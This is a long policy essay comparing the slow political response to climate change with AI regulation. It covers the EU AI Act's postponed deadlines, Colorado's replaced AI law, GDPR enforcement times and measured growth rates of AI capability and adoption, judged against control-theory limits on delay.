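Lack of knowledge was not the main cause of the delay. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked the forecasts that the oil company's own scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 per cent of them, depending on the method of comparison, correctly predicted later warming. For much of that period, the company publicly emphasised uncertainty.

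Voters had weaker evidence. Any one person's emissions do a tiny amount of harm to a very large number of people, many of them not yet born, and people can't tell what caused a heatwave just by experiencing it. Moxnes suggests that people look for signs of climate change in recent weather instead of in theory. *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (Egan and Mullin, 2012) found that when the past week had been about 1.7°C warmer than normal, Americans were one percentage point more likely to agree that there was solid evidence of global warming. The effect was small and soon faded. The common misunderstanding of how carbon dioxide accumulates gave people another reason to wait.

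Those who would pay for a correction were easier to organise. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Meng and Rode studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a national carbon market in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate did not. Meng and Rode used share prices to work out which companies investors expected to gain or lose if the bill became law, and compared this with how much each company spent on lobbying. They estimate that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. This is a substantial effect, but it also implies that the bill might well have failed without lobbying.

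A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country has a reason to let others go first. US agencies estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide when they assess new regulations. In *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office found that this estimate fell from about $50 to about $7 when the government stopped counting harm outside the United States. This suggests that a US government that cared only about its own citizens would have roughly a seventh as much incentive to cut emissions as one that counted harm everywhere, and smaller countries would have even less.

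It is less clear that this incentive explains what governments did. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that if free riding were the main obstacle, countries would make their own cuts depend on what others did. They find little sign of this: many governments adopted climate policies with no assurance that others would follow, and they did not abandon Kyoto when the United States stayed out. Aklin and Mildenberger think that conflict within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, explains more of the delay. If they are right, a treaty that solved free riding between states could still have failed in national parliaments.

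The last cause is discounting, the practice of counting future harm for less than present harm. At 5 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts for 76 cents today, while at 1.4 per cent it counts for about $25. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) puts the harm from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. A government can therefore change its estimate of the harm almost threefold without changing any of the science. Politicians facing an election in two years probably discount the future at a higher rate than any of these.

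In control theory terms, free riding and discounting mostly lowered the gain, meaning that governments saw the problem but responded weakly. Organised opposition also lowered the gain, and it lengthened the observation and decision lags by making the evidence seem less settled. Faster legislatures would have helped with only part of this.

### What late correction still achieved

According to Scoop's *UN emissions report*, UNEP expected in 2019 that the world would warm by 3.2°C even if countries kept their Paris commitments. The equivalent projection is now 2.6°C. Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. Emissions would double in about 41 years at the earlier rate and about 87 years at the later one.

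Not all of the fall in projected warming is real progress. When UNEP lowered its projections in 2025, changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, according to the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The projection for full delivery of the pledges was then 2.3 to 2.5°C and has since risen. *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), an account of UNEP's latest assessment by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, attributes the rise mainly to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker finds that government action has essentially stalled for five years, with advances in some countries cancelling out retreats in others.

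Xinhua reports that the world added seven times as much solar capacity between 2013 and 2025 as forecasters had expected in 2015, and that solar and wind power prevented 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. Solar, wind and electric vehicles together now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's demand for energy, but the remaining third is enough to keep emissions from falling steadily.

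Much of the clean technology that engineers developed was itself a result of policy. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik attribute about 60 per cent of the fall in solar panel prices between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity in Germany and Japan. These policies gave manufacturers a reason to do research and build bigger factories. By paying for expensive panels for years, a few governments helped make them cheap for everybody.

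These policies turned a correction into a positive feedback loop, which may be the most useful lesson of the case. As people bought more panels, panels became cheaper, so people bought even more. In the earlier equations, the corrective response to a given departure stays the same over time, whereas this loop got stronger with use. It also needs less political will as it continues, which might be why clean energy kept growing during the five years when government action stalled.

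Xinhua reports that countries or particular industries made 69 large emission cuts between 2000 and 2020, and that 63 of them came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy. This suggests that an effective policy can reduce emissions quickly, and that most of the decades of delay came before such policies existed. But the figure probably overstates the effect of policy, because countries adopted so many climate measures in those years that some large cuts would have followed a new measure by coincidence. It also covers only large cuts, so it doesn't measure how many policies achieved nothing.

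The small fall projected for 2026 has a different cause. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the 0.4 per cent decline in fossil emissions largely to the conflict in Iran and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which reduced oil use. The estimate ranges from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, and total carbon dioxide emissions will still reach a record because of fires and forest loss in south-east Asia. High oil prices can apparently reduce emissions as much in a few months as climate conferences do in several years, though the reduction may not last once the oil flows again.

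### How AI compares

The most obvious difference is speed. Since 1979 the excess carbon dioxide in the air has grown from about 59 parts per million to about 150, a doubling time of around 35 years. The 47 years since the Charney report are about 1.3 doubling times. For something that doubled every year, the same relative delay would be 16 months, less than the legislature in the insurance example spent on hearings and drafting alone. By the engineers' safety margin of 0.43 doubling times, the climate correction should have been working by about 1994, fifteen years after the report. With annual doubling, the same margin would be five months, and governments that missed the longer deadline might easily miss the shorter one. The comparison is rough, because the excess carbon dioxide grows with the economy and not by itself as in the equation.

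However, AI policy could have a much shorter effect lag, because a company can withdraw software in a day, while nobody can rebuild the world's power plants in a year. The largest AI models also come from a small number of companies with data centres that are easy to spot, while greenhouse gases come from more than a billion cars and countless boilers and farms. To slow AI development, a regulator would therefore have to deal with far fewer parties. Controlling how people use AI would be harder, since users are as scattered as car owners.

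A worker who loses a job to AI, or a patient whose insurance claim is denied by AI, knows immediately and can complain to a politician who is still in office, so the discounting of future harms should matter less than it did for the climate. But the loss of human influence is much vaguer than the loss of a job, and there is no equivalent of the carbon dioxide record to track it. People who worry about it may therefore be in the position of climate scientists before 1958, who had a plausible mechanism but no measurements.

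AI also seems easier to reverse physically than warming, because switching off a model leaves nothing in the atmosphere. But taking back the work depends on people still having the skills, institutions and power to do it, and the earlier sections gave some reasons for doubt. Warming is hard to reverse, but it does not remove a parliament's ability to legislate.

Many of the people harmed by climate change never had much political power over emissions to begin with. Pacific island states produce about 0.03 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, according to an expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *UN Environment Programme*, and they have very little say over the countries that produce the rest. People born in 2080 have no say today. The citizens of the large emitters, however, can still vote as the climate warms. The US Congress passed a major climate law twelve years after the Waxman-Markey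 bill died, and although a later Congress repealed much of that law, voters can elect another Congress.

Most of the people who stand to lose influence because of AI have votes and jobs today, and many live in the richest countries. They could respond earlier and more strongly than anyone did on behalf of the Pacific islands. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this advantage fades as the change goes on. A defeat in the first attempt would then do more harm than it did with the climate, because a better parliament elected later might no longer have the power to reverse it.

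Climate policy also had a physical theory. Charney's central estimate of 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide was still the IPCC's best estimate in 2021. Moxnes points out that without such a theory there would be no announced limit, and growth would continue until climate change itself reversed it. AI is closer to that situation, since no equation relates the number of AI systems to how much influence people still have. This is discouraging for advocates of feedforward for AI, because the forecast they would need doesn't exist, and when governments did have one for the climate, most of them waited for the harm anyway. Governments don't always wait, and in 1987 they agreed to restrict the gases that destroy the ozone layer. It would be a mistake to treat the climate as typical just because people have studied it closely.

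Climate policy may be too hopeful a guide to AI because technological progress made the correction easier. Solar panels got cheaper and took customers away from coal, so after a few decades the correction could partly pay for itself, whereas cheaper AI takes work away from people. Some technologies could help with AI too, such as tools that let a small agency inspect thousands of automated decisions, and governments could subsidise them early, as Germany and Japan did with solar power. But these tools would have to improve faster than the systems they check, while solar panels only had to compete with coal, which had stopped getting much cheaper long before.

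## The legal record: from enacting technology law to applying it

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027, another 40 months later. The Act therefore entered into force only about halfway between its proposal and the application of these rules, and regulators will need more time after that to investigate anyone.

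### What applies when

The Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems and leaves most other systems alone. Stand-alone high-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Others work inside products, such as medical devices and lifts, that already have their own safety rules. The duties for both kinds include human oversight, so they come closer than most of the Act to protecting human influence.

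The dates below come from *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliamentary Research Service timeline last updated in October 2026, and from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that changed them.

| Date | What applies | Originally due |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including one on social scoring | Same date |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities | Same date |
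| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins | Same date |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not postpone the eight original bans or the duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Companies launching new systems that generate text or images have had to mark the output as AI-made since August 2026. Those with systems already on the market got four extra months, less than the six the Commission had proposed. Legislators also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

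The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone rules would have applied. The EU therefore took about eight months to postpone duties that it had taken more than three years to enact. Changing a date is easier than writing a law, but legislators also used the omnibus to add the nudification ban, which was not among the Commission's main proposed changes. The ban took effect about a year after the omnibus was proposed. A narrow ban can apparently take effect quickly when most politicians agree on it and nobody has to write a technical standard first.

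The new dates delay the Act's duties and give companies another 16 months to market systems that will be exempt from them. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, and selling one unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring the systems they use into line. Many exemptions may be short because AI products change quickly, but a company could keep an old design in use to avoid the rules.

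### Why the rules were not ready

The Act sets duties in general terms, such as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these duties into procedures that a company can follow and an inspector can check. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and were still working on the rest. A published standard gives companies the legal presumption only after the Commission has checked that it matches the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

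Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. The committee is also one of the largest and most diverse in European standard-setting, and it works by consensus. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exception, they would skip the final vote on a draft that did well in public consultation and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but it means publishing standards with known objections unanswered.

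Member states were also late in naming the authorities that would oversee the Act. The deadline was 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before it, and Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Germany was among those that missed it. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, only nine of the 27 had named both required authorities by 17 June 2026, and another 12 had proposals pending. The Commission can take a late state to court, but that would start another slow procedure.

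A newly named authority still needs staff. The European Commission estimated, according to a Council of the European Union paper, that its AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new supervisory role, 15 of whom could move from other work. If member states kept the same tasks, they would need 117 between them. Centralising the work would therefore require fewer staff, but both numbers are small for supervising an industry whose products hundreds of millions of Europeans use.

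### The argument over postponement

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) makes the industry's case that the Act was not ready for implementation. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, pay for it, and perhaps redo the work later. Small firms would have found this hardest because they have fewer lawyers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, the new dates are meant to prevent legal uncertainty. Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

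*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The estimate counts administrative costs but not harm to people the rules would have protected in the meantime. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and many campaigners and citizens told the Commission they saw no need for it.

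Legal scholars have criticised the omnibus for different reasons. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier, in *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?*, consider it legitimate to worry that the EU is diluting its protection of rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and complains that the EU gave itself more time without fixing them.

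The case for some delay seems strong, since inspectors can't do much without a standard to apply or an agency to employ them. It is less clear that every duty needed to be delayed. A bank could keep records of its automated loan decisions, or have someone review refusals, without a finished European standard. Legislators could have kept the original date for such duties and postponed only those that depended on standards.

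The Commission originally wanted the stand-alone rules to apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Some industry groups wanted a full year after the standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. Under a flexible start, companies that help write the standards could also have postponed their own duties by working slowly. Only one standard was out by October 2026, so the flexible start would probably have come close to the final deadline anyway.

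### Colorado's law, replaced before it applied

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad AI law in any US state, aimed at discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or medical care. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried to amend it in their regular 2025 session and in a special session that August, but could not agree on substantive changes. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) reports that they moved the date to 30 June 2026 to give themselves more time. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before that date, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

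The 2024 law would have imposed four main duties on companies, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes:

- to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination
- to assess the impact of their systems every year
- to run a risk management programme
- to tell the attorney general about any discrimination they found

The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, and the other two requirements do not appear in the firm's summary of what remains. Companies will still have to tell people when they use AI in an important decision and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can ask a human to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

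That condition could weaken the right over time. A lender that has dismissed the staff who used to judge applications could argue that human review is no longer commercially reasonable, so automating more might reduce its obligations to customers. The law would also do little for the patients in the earlier insurance example. According to another law firm's note, Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, are generally exempt from the explanation and review rules.

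Colorado repealed and replaced its law for reasons other than missing standards. Technology companies warned that they might avoid doing business in the state, and Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The federal government joined the lawsuit after a December 2025 executive order singled out the law. The lawsuit also threatens the replacement, because the repeal gave xAI 28 days to revise its complaint to challenge the new law.

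The waiting period before a law takes effect favours its opponents, because companies can already work out what the law will cost them while nobody has yet benefited from it. Colorado's 2024 law was repealed before anyone had used their right under it to find out why a lender had turned them down. If the law had been in force for five years, some people would probably have defended it from experience, and companies that had already paid to comply would have had less to gain from repeal.

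The attorney general's detailed rules are due by the day the replacement law takes effect. They are meant to clarify when AI "materially influences" a decision, which determines who has to comply. Companies could therefore find out whether the law covers them only on the day it takes effect, much as European companies would have without the omnibus.

### After the start date: data protection cases

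The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how long correction can still take once a law applies. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, legislators adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018, as planned. Within days, campaigners filed complaints against several large technology companies. The table shows how long national regulators took to decide four of these cases.

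| Company | Regulator | Decision | Months from complaint | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France | January 2019 | 8 | €50 million |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | July 2021 | 38 | €746 million |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Ireland | December 2022 | 55 | €390 million |
| LinkedIn | Ireland | October 2024 | 77 | €310 million |

All four complaints concerned the use of personal data for advertising under the same law, yet the slowest case took almost ten times as long as the fastest. Procedure explains part of the difference. The French regulator could decide alone because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. In the other cases, the regulator in the country where the company had its European headquarters had to lead the investigation and consult its counterparts elsewhere. So many of these headquarters are in Ireland that the Irish regulator became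 responsible for much of the industry.

Consultation also changed the result. Ireland's regulator had proposed to accept Meta's legal basis for personalised advertising and to fine Facebook no more than €36 million. Other regulators objected, and the European board that settles such disputes overruled Ireland's regulator. A faster procedure without consultation would have produced a weaker correction.

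Companies can also appeal, and the first court ruling on Amazon's fine came only in March 2025. In late 2025 the EU adopted deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations, with extensions for complex ones. The deadlines apply from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

If AI Act cases took as long as these four, a complaint filed about a stand-alone high-risk system on the first possible day would lead to a decision between August 2028 and May 2034. Some cases may move faster, because the omnibus lets the AI Office directly supervise systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. When a national authority asks the office to investigate such a system, it has four months to say whether it will act, but it has no equivalent deadline for finishing an investigation.

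Some companies changed their practices when the GDPR began to apply, before any major fine, but the change did not last. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15 per cent fewer outside technology providers for EU users a week after the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the number had returned to its earlier level. Slow enforcement may explain the return, but websites may also have found ways to use the same providers lawfully.

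The time US agencies take to turn a statute into detailed rules varies similarly widely. *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that 58 workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took between 15 months and 19 years to develop, and more than seven years on average. The law firm Davis Polk tracked 390 rules required by the Dodd-Frank Act, which was passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. After six years, agencies had finished about 70 per cent of the rules and had not yet proposed another fifth of them.

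These areas may be unusually difficult. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, found only weak evidence that procedural requirements had seriously slowed federal rulemaking as a whole. Workplace safety rules tend to impose large costs on organised industries, which often challenge them in court, so the agency has to build a thorough case for each rule. A routine rule that nobody opposes can be issued much faster.

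### What the waiting time is good for

Organizations need time to comply with a complicated law. A hospital can't replace its diagnostic software overnight, and a sudden ban on software without the right paperwork could harm patients. Many companies did not know what personal data they held, and the GDPR's two-year transition gave them time to find out.

With time, legislators can also notice mistakes. The original AI Act defined "safety component" so vaguely that ordinary convenience features could have been classed as high-risk, and the omnibus narrowed the definition. It also moved machinery under its own safety law so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules.

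An even better example comes from before enactment. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, which were under way when ChatGPT appeared. If the EU had passed the original text within a year, its AI law would have largely overlooked the technology people were about to start using. Under Kim's model, this would have counted as a success simply because the law was early.

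Legislators can correct a law after it starts to apply, as the EU did with its AI literacy rules. Delaying a law is most valuable when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, and when somebody uses the time to find mistakes. Repeated postponement can waste that time. A company that prepared early for August 2026 spent money sooner than it had to, while a competitor that had not prepared lost nothing. Both have reason to prepare later next time, which would make the next deadline harder to keep.

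### Whether the lag grows as the date approaches

Both AI laws had a planned implementation lag, which legislators lengthened shortly before the duties would have applied. In the EU, the lag grew from 24 months to 40 for stand-alone systems and from 36 to 48 for AI in regulated products. In Colorado, it grew from about 20 months to 31, counting from the signing of the first law, and legislators also weakened the duties.

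Two laws are a small sample, and people write about these two partly because they were postponed. The GDPR took effect on time, as did the AI Act's original bans and its duties for general-purpose models. So implementation lag can grow, but it does not always do so. It seems most likely to grow when a duty is expensive for organised companies and also depends on work that others have yet to finish. The EU's high-risk duties had both features, so it is hard to separate the two causes there. Colorado is better evidence for the political cause, since its legislators postponed the law because they could not agree on what it should require.

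This complicates the earlier equations, which treat gain and delay as independent. If stronger rules attract more opposition and need more preparation, raising the gain also lengthens the delay. When a legislature tries to make up for a late start with a more demanding law, the law may then apply even later, or a later legislature may weaken it before it applies.

A growing lag is also hard to plan for. In August 2024, someone working out how strict the stand-alone rules needed to be would have assumed that the problem would grow for 24 months before the rules applied. If the problem doubled every year, the extra 16 months would make it two and a half times as large as planned.

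## Measurements: the pace of AI against the pace of political response

The best-known growth rate in debates about AI, and the fastest, is that of AI capabilities. It is probably the wrong rate to use in the stability limit, which needs the growth rate of whatever the correction is meant to hold down. If a society wants people to keep deciding insurance claims, the relevant rate is how fast people lose that role. More capable models can cause that loss only once insurers use them. Researchers have measured capability in detail and adoption fairly well, but they have hardly measured the loss of human influence.

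### Capability, and the trouble with its units

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the experts take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle, and that the model usually works several times faster than a person.

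The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Growth has since been faster. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

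The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

How much progress a doubling of task length represents depends on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

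*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows that the measured pace of AI progress depends heavily on the unit used. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each problem became the benchmark. A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing time counted as twice as good. By this measure, the best models have doubled in skill every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), and Claude Opus 5.5 is now 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Final scores, which ignore computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

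The maximum political delay would be 4.3 months under the first figure and 21 months under the second. AI and politics are the same in both calculations, so a capability trend alone cannot set a deadline. A share of decisions is a better measure because its unit is what people care about.

Performance on real work is also much lower than the benchmarks imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's chart to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. If real work improved as fast as the benchmarks, a 133-fold gap would mean a delay of about two and a half years. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark horizon, so the delay is getting longer. Hong (2026),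 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of employees.

AI may be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase. Doubling the growth rate would halve the tolerable delay.

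### Adoption

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and, by OpenAI's count, 1.2 billion in September 2026. The doubling time rose from under eight months to about 20. Some of this slowdown was inevitable because a product with a billion users has fewer new people to reach. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that in some countries more than half the population used AI, while adoption probably remained below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

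Surveys of AI use at work show how much people have handed over to AI better than counts of users do, since those counts include people who ask a chatbot for one recipe a week. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025, doubling about every 16 months. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimates that the share of American work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent in nine months, doubling about every 19 months. Both figures are more than a year old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

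### Loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest labour's share of income as one measure. In American businesses outside farming, it fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. But it had been falling slowly since about 2000, so AI cannot explain most of the decline, and such a slow change has no meaningful doubling time.

Young workers' jobs give a clearer signal. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the gap doubles about every 22 months. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut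 hiring in Canada. Employment is also an imperfect measure of people's influence, because someone can lose a job and still vote, or keep a job in which an AI system makes all the decisions.

There is even less evidence on delegated decisions. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that users handed over a whole task in 39 per cent of conversations with its Claude chatbot, up from 27 per cent about eight months earlier. This implies a doubling time of about 15 months, but the figure covers only one product's users, and most of what they delegate is not a decision about other people.

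Liu (2026) explains in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* why official statistics are likely to miss this kind of change. Embodied AI acts through a physical machine, such as a warehouse robot. When robots take over moving goods around a warehouse, the staff still pick, pack and deal with problems. Employment figures count these workers as employed but generally don't show that their tasks, pace and autonomy have changed.

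Liu proposes measuring three delays in each industry:

- The observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible.
- The institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a changed legal obligation or a formal competition review. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it.
- The distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

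Liu adds that the share of deployments that are reported matters as much as the dates, because a regulator that responds within weeks to the few robots it knows about is still slow.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the first study of young workers' jobs by Brynjolfsson and colleagues came out 33 months later. If the signal still counts as unverified because economists disagree, the observational lag has passed four years and the institutional lag has not begun.

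### Tolerable and actual delays

The table converts each doubling time into two limits on delay from control theory. The first is 0.43 doubling times, which includes a safety margin, and the second is 1.44 doubling times, the longest delay at which a proportional corrector can still work. In the last row, the loss of influence is assumed to follow an S-shaped curve and to take between 10 and 40 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level.

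The EU's AI Act will take 79 months to go from proposal to application of its stand-alone high-risk rules. That count excludes the time before the proposal and any enforcement afterwards. The EU's data protection law took 76 months by the same count. The ban on "nudification" apps, one of the faster cases, took about 12 months.

| Quantity | Doubling time (months) | Longest delay with safety margin (months) | Longest possible delay (months) | 79 months as a multiple of the longest possible delay | Basis |
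|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks | 4.3 (3.7–5.1) | 1.9 (1.6–2.2) | 6.2 (5.3–7.4) | 13 | Measured, but the unit is arbitrary |
| AI research skill, by computing needed | 3.0 (1.7–5.0) | 1.3 (0.7–2.2) | 4.3 (2.5–7.2) | 18 | Measured, but the unit is arbitrary |
| AI research skill, by final score | 14.6 | 6 | 21 | 3.8 | Measured, but the unit is arbitrary |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 20 | 9 | 29 | 2.7 | Company figures, 2025–26 |
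| US firms using AI | 16 | 7 | 23 | 3.4 | Survey, 2023–25 |
| US work hours using AI | 19 | 8 | 27 | 2.9 | Survey, 2024–25 |
| Employment gap for young workers | 22 | 10 | 32 | 2.5 | Guess from two estimates |
| Whole tasks delegated to Claude | 15 | 6 | 22 | 3.6 | Guess from one product |
| Loss of human influence | 19–76 | 8–33 | 27–109 | 0.7–2.9 | Guess, assuming 10 to 40 years |

A law that takes 79 months is too slow for every quantity with data behind it, including those based on guesses. It falls within the longest possible delay only if the loss of influence takes at least 29 years to spread, and within the engineers' safety margin only if the spread takes about 96 years. A 12-month response is fast enough for everything except the two fastest capability measures, but it stays within the safety margin only if influence declines slowly.

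These limits have the same weaknesses as the linear model, and where growth is slowing, as ChatGPT's is, politics has more time than they imply. Quick everyday corrections, such as customers and professionals refusing to use AI, do not loosen the adoption limits any further, though critics of gradual disempowerment rely on them. The surveys counted what firms and workers did after these corrections had taken effect, so the measured growth rates already include them.

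### Months or decades

In their yearly report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. A major law can take years even after the evidence is in, so the gap in speed is larger than the dilemma alone suggests. Between the report's first two editions, the length of coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. Bengio and colleagues also began issuing shorter updates between editions because one report a year could not keep up.

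In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI's main economic and social effects to take decades, which would give existing institutions time to adapt. They accept that AI methods improve quickly, but companies then have to turn the methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and, slowest of all, organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

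METR's chart is not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since it measures the stage that they agree is fast. The poor results on real work support their view. Adoption figures fit it less well, because hundreds of millions of people took up AI within three years, faster than they took up the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that using a chatbot is like plugging in an electric lamp, and that reorganising work around AI, like redesigning factories around electricity, comes later. The share of work hours that involve AI is the better test, and in 2025 it was below 6 per cent.

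If they are right and the change takes forty years, a political response could take up to nine years and still work in principle, according to the last row of the table. With a safety margin, it could take a little under three. Their timetable therefore leaves enough time for an ordinary law only without the margin.

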